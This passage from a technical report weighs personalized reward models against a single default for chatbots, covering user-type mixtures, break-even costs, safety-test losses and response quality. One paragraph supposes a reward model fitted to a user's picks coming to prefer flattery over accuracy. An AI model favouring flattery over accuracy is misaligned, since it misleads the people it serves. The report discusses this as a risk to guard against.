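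Their main results cover this clustering and the chatbots they trained afterwards, not the mixture's pairwise accuracy for new users. They do report accuracy for a single reward model trained on different proportions of data from the two groups.

| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
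| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Average accuracy across users can hide this failure. At 10:1, the average would be 68.9% for a population with the same proportions as the training data, almost the same as the 68.6% at 1:1. Adding a second type that raised the minority's accuracy from 42% to 70% would raise the average by only 2.5 points. A developer who chooses K by average accuracy alone could therefore reject a type that greatly improves accuracy for one user in eleven.

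### Types that depend on the prompt

Some mixtures group choices instead of people. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) runs EM on small random batches and calculates a separate set of membership probabilities for every choice. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains K reward models, called heads, and a router, a small network that uses the prompt to set each head's weight. Ana could then get one head's scores for a question about grief and another's for a question about a blocked sink. This suits people whose tastes depend on the situation, but K is no longer the number of user types.

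Shen and colleagues prove that if the population is a mixture of groups, the log loss of any single Bradley–Terry model has a lower bound that rises with the variance between the groups' preferences. This variance may not affect pairwise accuracy. For example, if one group picks a response 95% of the time and an equally large group picks it 55% of the time, the best prediction is the same for both groups. Knowing a user's group reduces the average log loss from 0.56 to 0.44 but leaves accuracy at 75%.

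MiCRo's tests use rated qualities, such as clarity or humor, in place of users. The router learns from 50 examples per quality, each with a written description of what the user wants. In what Shen and colleagues call the unseen-user setting, they trained on one dataset and tested on another, RPR, which has nine qualities. MiCRo averaged 81.0% accuracy against a single head's 80.0% after training on a large general dataset, and 81.3% against 77.5% after training on HelpSteer2.

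Training and testing on RPR itself gave a much larger lead of 16.2 points, but most of that did not come from adapting to the user's request. A mixture with fixed weights, which is a shared model, already beat the single head by 12.4 points. The single head was also poorly trained for this test, scoring 65.9% while one trained on the general dataset scored 80.0%.

Shen et al. and Chidambaram et al. both treat K as a hyperparameter, which the developer has to choose. Shen et al. found that too few heads could limit performance, but accuracy stayed fairly stable as K increased further.

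### Choosing the number

A developer should add types until predictions for unseen users stop improving. That requires three separate groups of people:

1. Train models with one, two, three, five and perhaps eight types on the first group, using several random starts for each because EM can settle on a poor solution.
2. Assign each person in the second group using a few of their choices, then measure accuracy and log loss on their other choices.
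3. Pick the smallest number of types whose result is within about one standard error of the best.
4. Measure the gain over the one-type model on the third group, once.

The candidates have to include the one-type model, or the procedure will find more than one type in any population. The third group is necessary because the best of several noisy results tends to be partly due to luck. Repeating the procedure with different splits shows whether the answer is stable. If two types do best on one split and seven on another, the right number is still uncertain. A developer who only ranks drafts can ignore the log loss.

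The number of choices used to assign a user to a type should match the number new users will provide. If the types disagree on 27% of pairs, a user's first five choices have a 21% chance of including no such pair, in which case they give almost no evidence of the user's type. With ten choices, the chance is 4%. The same population may therefore justify three types if users make 50 choices but only one if they make five.

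Several easier measures can keep favouring more types when predictions have stopped improving:

- **Training fit.** A model with an extra type can always copy the smaller model and leave the new type unused, so the best possible fit to the training data never gets worse. With as many types as users, each type can memorize one person's choices, mistakes included.
- **Cluster separation.** *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) judges its groups of users partly by how compact and well separated they are, and reports that its method keeps its advantage over others as the number of clusters grows. Such scores can compare clustering methods, but a high score doesn't prove that types exist. Suppose everyone chooses between religious and secular replies by tossing a coin, and the developer records each person's share of religious choices out of five. The share can take only six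 values, so six clusters are perfectly compact and separate, though the users are identical.
- **Variance explained.** In the example with evenly spread weights, this reached 99% with ten types although there were no types to find. An embedding of users can also vary in ways that don't affect their choices, such as how generously they rate responses.
- **The best type for each test.** Shen and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever head did best on each quality, which averaged 92.1% on RPR. With the router choosing the weights, accuracy was 82.2%. Adding a head can only raise the first figure, because the test results themselves select the winner.

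### The number for each dataset

For simulated users and rated qualities, researchers set the number when they build the data.

| Dataset | Number built in |
|---|---|
| Reddit summaries relabeled by length | 2 groups |
| GPT-4 annotators in MaxMin-RLHF | 2 groups in each dataset |
| Statements about interests in PAL | 2 to 6 groups |
| P-SOUPS, as Dong and colleagues used it | 6 profiles |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models, mixed in any proportion |
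| RPR | 9 rated qualities |

PersonalLLM has roughly ten types when its users are very diverse. When users blend several models, ten is only the rank.

For real people, the answer differs little between datasets:

- **Pick-a-Pic:** one, but Chen and colleagues assumed this number and did not estimate it from the data.
- **Reddit summaries with the original choices:** no established number. Meta Reward Modeling's small gain from blending two components is some evidence for a second component but not for two types of people.
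- **PRISM:** no established number. The same method gained even less here, and P-GenRM's 50 clusters of written preferences added little to its accuracy.
- **Community Alignment:** no established number, and no gain from per-user weights.

Eldagla and colleagues compared ranks from 1 to 20 on real people's choices and found that accuracy stayed flat. They tested on new conversation turns from users already seen in training. They tuned the learning rate and penalties at rank 8 and used the same settings at every rank, so tuning each rank separately might have slightly improved accuracy at some of them.

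For text responses like those in PRISM or Community Alignment, one user type is therefore the sensible starting point. A developer should add a second only if it improves predictions for unseen users, or for an identifiable minority among them.

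## Deciding between one default and customization

Users have to put in effort before personalization benefits them, so whether a measured gain is worth that effort depends on its size and on how long they keep using the assistant.

### The break-even point

Suppose Ana makes n comparisons so that the developer can fit her weights. Let c be the cost of one comparison relative to the cost of one wrongly chosen response. If c is 1, making a comparison is as much of a nuisance to her as receiving the draft she likes less. With a gain of g, she gets g fewer wrong responses per later choice on average, so her comparisons pay for themselves after

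n × c / g later choices.

A later choice is any time the assistant picks between two drafts for her. The table shows the break-even point for 30 comparisons.

| Gain | Later choices needed if c = 1 | Later choices needed if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 | 60 |
| 3 points | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 point | 3,000 | 600 |
| 0 points | Never | Never |

Someone who asks five questions a day would need 200 days to make 1,000 choices. If people already choose between two displayed responses in ordinary use, c is close to zero, and even a small gain soon makes up for the effort of choosing.

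More comparisons usually mean a larger gain, so the developer also has to decide when to stop asking. In the experiment by Barreto and colleagues with rule-based simulated users, ten comparisons gave a gain of 8 points and would break even after 125 later choices if c is 1. Thirty gave 14 points and would break even after 214. The extra 20 comparisons added 6 points, so they would break even only after 333 later choices. A user who will make 200 later choices would be better off stopping at ten.

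The formula treats all wrong responses as equally bad. Many ranking errors involve two drafts that the user likes almost equally, so they do little harm. But an unwanted sermon after a death in the family could make someone stop using the assistant permanently. The formula therefore overstates the value of personalization if it mainly reorders near-ties and understates it if it mainly prevents serious mistakes.

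It also leaves out privacy. Ana's weights or written profile could reveal her religion. Dong and colleagues say deployed systems would need strong safeguards against misuse of such data. Fitted weights have a privacy advantage. Barreto and colleagues' method needs only non-identifying labels for the people who supply training data, and a new user's weights could be fitted locally with modest computing resources.

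Customization also adds maintenance work. Weights fitted to one set of components are meaningless for another, so a developer who retrains the components has to refit every user's weights. To do that, the developer must either store users' past choices or ask for new ones.

Finally, people's tastes change. Suppose Ana's gain halves every 500 choices as her fitted weights go out of date. A gain that starts at 3 points would prevent about 22 wrong responses in total, too few to make up for the 30 comparisons needed to fit her weights. A gain that starts at 10 points would still make up for them, but after about 390 choices instead of the 300 it would take if the gain stayed constant.

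### How the gain is spread across users

An average gain of 2 points could mean that every user gains 2 points, or that 10% of users gain 20 points and the rest gain nothing. With 30 comparisons per user and c at 1, the formula gives a break-even point of 1,500 later choices in both cases. But in the second case, the users who benefit break even after 150 choices and the other 90% never do.

Asking 1,000 such users for 30 comparisons each would take 30,000 comparisons to help 100 people. If five well-chosen comparisons could identify those 100, and only they made the other 25, the total would fall to 7,500. The break-even point for the whole group would fall to 375 later choices. Real screening would make mistakes, but the example shows why a developer might offer personalization to some users even when the average gain doesn't justify offering it to everyone.

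An average can also hide losses for individual users. Dong and colleagues report accuracy separately for eight simulated users from PersonalLLM, all seen in training. User 8 agrees with the majority only a third of the time. The table shows how much each of three methods changed each user's accuracy relative to the shared model, in percentage points.

| User | Shared model | Separate model per user | Learned user embeddings | GPO |
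|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | +4 | +7 | 0 |
| 2 | 82% | −2 | +1 | −36 |
| 3 | 82% | −5 | +3 | −6 |
| 4 | 78% | +2 | +10 | +1 |
| 5 | 86% | +3 | 0 | −6 |
| 6 | 73% | +16 | +22 | +11 |
| 7 | 58% | +15 | +30 | −9 |
| 8 | 35% | +36 | +22 | +46 |
| Average | 72% | +9 | +12 | 0 |

GPO's average gain was almost exactly zero, but it raised user 8's accuracy from 35% to 81% and cut user 2's from 82% to 46%. Learned embeddings had the best average, but user 8 reached only 57% with them, compared with 71% with a separate model. A developer who cares most about the worst-served users might therefore choose a different method from one who cares about the average. The paper reports that separate models and learned embeddings both improved accuracy over the base model for all eight users, but users 2 and 3 did worse with separate models than with the shared one.

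There is little evidence so far that personalization produces large gains for a minority of real users. In the Community Alignment experiment by Eldagla and colleagues, adding per-user terms barely changed average accuracy for seen users. If a tenth of those users had gained 20 points, the average would have risen by 2 points unless accuracy had fallen for the others. There may still be users who could gain that much but whom this method failed to help.

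With enough data on each person, a developer can test directly which users benefit from personalization. If the shared and personalized models disagree on 30% of a user's pairs, 60 test choices give a standard error of about 7 percentage points for that user's gain. A true gain of 20 points would usually stand out, but a gain of 3 points would not. Among thousands of users, some would appear to gain 20 points by chance.

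### Losses on safety and reasoning tests

A reward model fitted to people's tastes could become worse at judgments that shouldn't depend on taste. Dong and colleagues checked this with RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models on safety, reasoning and chat. They warn that personalization can reduce performance on safety and reasoning by up to 20%, a loss they call a "personalization tax". The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy, relative to a ready-made reward model, after further training on each dataset.

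| Training data | Model | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated users) | Shared | −22 | −26 | −31 |
| | Separate model per user | −10 | −7 | −20 |
| | User identifier in the prompt | −22 | −30 | −22 |
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | Shared | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| | Separate model per user | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| | User identifier in the prompt | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| Reddit summaries (real labelers) | Shared | −5 | −1 | −1 |
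| | Separate model per user | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| | User identifier in the prompt | +1 | −1 | +1 |

The large declines occurred only with simulated users, and personalization does not seem to have caused them. On all three datasets, the shared model declined more than the separate models on every test. Further training on data about tone and detail probably made the reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. The separate models may have declined less because each was trained on only one person's share of the data. Training a better default on narrow data probably carries a similar risk.

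These averages could still hide harm to particular users. Someone who consistently picks flattering replies could end up with a reward model that prefers flattery to accuracy, and Dong and colleagues also mention filter bubbles and political polarization as risks. In a model with shared components, the developer could guard against such harm by including a safety component with the same weight for everyone. Barreto and colleagues expect components for agreed qualities such as safety and factuality to be easy to add. The developer could then repeat the safety test with the most extreme weights fitted to any user and compare the results with the shared model's.

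### From accurate predictions to better responses

The break-even formula assumes that a more accurate reward model gives Ana better responses. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption and found only a weak connection between reward model accuracy and response quality.

They used reward-guided decoding, which steers a chatbot while it writes. The chatbot produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method takes the most likely next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

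log-probability under the chatbot + λ × reward for the text so far,

where λ sets the strength of the steering. One chatbot can serve everyone this way. Training a separate version for each user would take far more computing, and the developer would have to manage additional parameters for every person.

A reward model now has to score fragments, which is difficult because it learns from finished responses. Both replies to the grieving user might begin with "I'm so sorry for your loss", and the model can't predict from those words which reply Ana would prefer.

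Rezk and colleagues measured policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On the Reddit summaries, the rankings of methods by reward accuracy and by policy accuracy agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's τ between 0.08 and 0.31 depending on the chatbot's size. Ignoring ties, this means that the more accurate of two reward models also had the higher policy accuracy only 54% to 65% of the time. On a small PRISM test, VPL's reward accuracy was almost 10 points below the shared model's, but its policy accuracy was about the same.

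Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that already exist. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and their titles. The preferred response is the researcher's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a similar paper. The chatbot then writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words it shares with the real one. These are the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters.

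| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| No reward model or examples | – | 45.5 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of more than 33 points in reward accuracy made almost no difference to the titles. For chatbots with at least 3 billion parameters, putting the author's past examples in the prompt worked better than any reward model, and Rezk and colleagues recommend that developers do this instead.

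That recommendation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The shared model reached 85% with no information about the author, so matching a title to the abstract's topic must be enough to decide most pairs, leaving few that test personal taste. ROUGE scores were nearly identical at every chatbot size, which suggests that the reward models hardly changed the chatbot's wording. The comparison also didn't include a prompt with another researcher's titles, so some of the benefit could come from seeing any good examples of titles.

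The choice of decoding method also matters. When an assistant generates several complete drafts and picks the best, the reward model scores complete responses, which is what it was trained to do. Rezk and colleagues did not test this method because they consider it too slow for personalized text. Barreto and colleagues tested it with 500 simulated users and up to 40 drafts per prompt. After 30 choices from each user, the reward-feature model's picks beat the shared model's, and its advantage grew with the number of drafts.

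*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) also reports gains from picking among finished drafts. Choosing among 64 drafts, its personalized ranking model picked better responses than any of four general reward models on all nine datasets. It beat the best of them by 1.0 to 4.8 points on ROUGE-L, a related measure of overlap scored from 0 to 100. But the general models were used off the shelf, so ordinary training on suitable data, rather than personalization, may explain part of the lead.

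*Personalized RewardBench* provides weaker evidence of a gap between predicting preferences and generating good responses, because it compared only six reward models. The rank correlation between the models' accuracy on a PRISM-based test and the quality of the resulting chatbots was 0.09 when the reward model picked among drafts and 0.14 when it trained the chatbot.

A high win rate isn't convincing if the reward model that guided the writing also scores it. In the Pref-LaMP experiment, the shared reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but the guided titles' overlap with the authors' real titles was only 0.3 to 1.6 points higher.

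### People's judgments of personalized responses

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers (an appendix says 25) to judge responses personalized with PReF. All were graduate students or postdocs at Harvard or MIT with a focus on science and technology. Each volunteer chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to fit the person's weights, and the last 15 compared a personalized response with GPT-4o's default response. The volunteers didn't know the task had two parts. They preferred the personalized response 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

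This result is encouraging because the components came entirely from simulated users and the volunteers had made only 15 choices. Getting the preferred response 67% of the time instead of 33% is a gain of 34 points. With that gain, a user would get 15 extra preferred responses, one for each comparison made, within about 44 later responses, or about 100 if the gain is at the lower end of the interval.

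However, the baseline was the default response, not one picked by a shared reward model. The researchers had GPT-4o revise the default response in many styles, such as more formal or more humorous, and PReF picked the revision that best fitted the person's weights. A shared model picking from the same revisions might have done nearly as well if most of the volunteers liked, say, shorter and more confident answers. The 67% therefore measures the combined effect of revising, selecting and personalizing.

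Some volunteers preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. With 15 comparisons each, chance alone would give their win rates a standard deviation of about 12 points. The published interval is about twice as wide as it would be if all the comparisons were independent. If the researchers calculated the interval across people, that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, so the volunteers probably differed in how much they liked the personalized responses. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the few style attributes they used did not benefit some people.

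A fairer test would give both reward models the same drafts and ask unseen users to choose between the drafts each model scores highest. If the models' top drafts differ on a share s of prompts, and users prefer the personalized model's draft with probability w when they do, the gain is s × (2w − 1). This gain can go into the break-even formula without assuming that accuracy carries over to responses. For example, if s is 20% and w is 60%, the gain is 4 percentage points, and a user who made 30 comparisons would break even after 750 later responses.

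### The case for customization

A shared reward model can't serve users well when their preferences conflict, because it mispredicts the same minority's preferences every time, however much data it has. This is unfair to that minority as well as inaccurate. A small average gain from personalization could be very valuable if it goes to those users.

Comparisons can also reveal tastes that people can't put into words. Barreto and colleagues point out that users often can't fully explain why they prefer one response to another, and may not even know some of their own criteria. Ana might never think to ask for shorter sentences, but her choices could show that she likes them.

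A shared model's failure on questions that divide users shows only that personalization could help. Whether it does in practice depends on how often users' real questions divide them, how consistently they choose, and whether a few comparisons are enough to learn their tastes.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) tries to explain why some studies find gains from personalization while others find that shared models do as well or better. It analyzes regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice for each user, and identifies diversity among users as the condition for success. When a personalized method works well, its regret stops growing, because it falls short only while it is learning a user's taste. For example, if everyone in the training data were like Ben, nothing in the data would lead the model to learn a component for religious comfort, so it could not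 learn from Ana's choices that she likes it. A developer would therefore need to train on data from diverse people before concluding that personalization doesn't work.

### The case for one default

For real people outside the training data, measured gains from fitted weights have mostly been below about 1 point or negative. Rezk and colleagues' shared model scored 64.5% on the choices of 139 unseen PRISM participants, while seven personalized methods scored between 49.1% and 62.7%, with PReF the highest. They also could not reproduce LoRe's published PRISM results with its released code.

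Improving the shared model has given larger gains than personalization. In the experiment by Eldagla and colleagues, training the shared model on pooled choices added 4.3 points on PRISM. New users did not have to make any comparisons first, so the benefit began with their first question.

Users can also say what they want. In the preliminary test for P-GenRM, giving o3 the participants' written instructions for an ideal chatbot raised its accuracy on PRISM by 1.8 points. If writing an instruction takes as much effort as five comparisons, the gain makes up for that effort after about 280 later choices when c is 1. The gain is uncertain, but no fitted-weight method has a better-supported result on PRISM.

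The case for one default also has weaknesses. Most of the negative results come from small reward models or fixed embeddings, and better models or embeddings might capture tastes that these missed. P-GenRM's gains of 2 to 5.5 points suggest that larger improvements may be possible, though some of those gains may come from its reasoning rather than from personalization. As shared models improve, they remove errors that affect all users, so a growing proportion of the remaining errors will concern individual taste.

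Written instructions cover only what people think to mention. In the simulated PRISM test by Shenfeld and colleagues, PReF beat participants' own instructions, although the test design favoured PReF. A sensible comparison would give real users both options and ask them to judge the results.

### Choosing between the options

A developer can improve the default model, let users choose explicit settings, offer versions for a few types of users, or adapt the model to each person. The table lists the evidence that would favour each option.

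| Option | Effort for the user | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Better default | None | The shared model still makes many errors on pairs where most people agree |
| Explicit settings | Choosing an option or writing a sentence | Users can name what they want, and their later choices match it |
| A few types | A few comparisons | Two or more types predict unseen users' choices better than one, and the same types appear in different samples |
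| Individual adaptation | Typically 10 to 50 comparisons | New users prefer the results to those from a shared model and from settings, and the gain lasts long enough to pay back |

The Reddit summaries support improving the default, because most of the shared model's errors on them involved preferences that the labelers had in common.

Settings suit preferences that are easy to name and important to get right. A switch for religious content would work for Ana from her first message, and she could turn it off for medical questions. The system also wouldn't need to infer her religion from her choices. The developer still has to check that the switch changes the responses as users expect and doesn't make them worse in other ways.

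User types would be most useful if people fell into a few clear groups that were hard to describe on a settings page, but researchers have so far found no stable number of types among real users. Types are easier to test than individual weights, because a developer can test the safety of three reward models more thoroughly than that of a million sets of weights.

Individual adaptation makes most sense for people who use an assistant heavily and whose tastes are unusual, stable and hard to describe. A developer could offer it to volunteers first, starting each person from the shared model and their chosen settings. Volunteers probably expect to benefit more than other users do, so a gain among them wouldn't justify making everyone compare responses. But if even volunteers gain nothing beyond what the settings provide, offering it more widely would be hard to justify.
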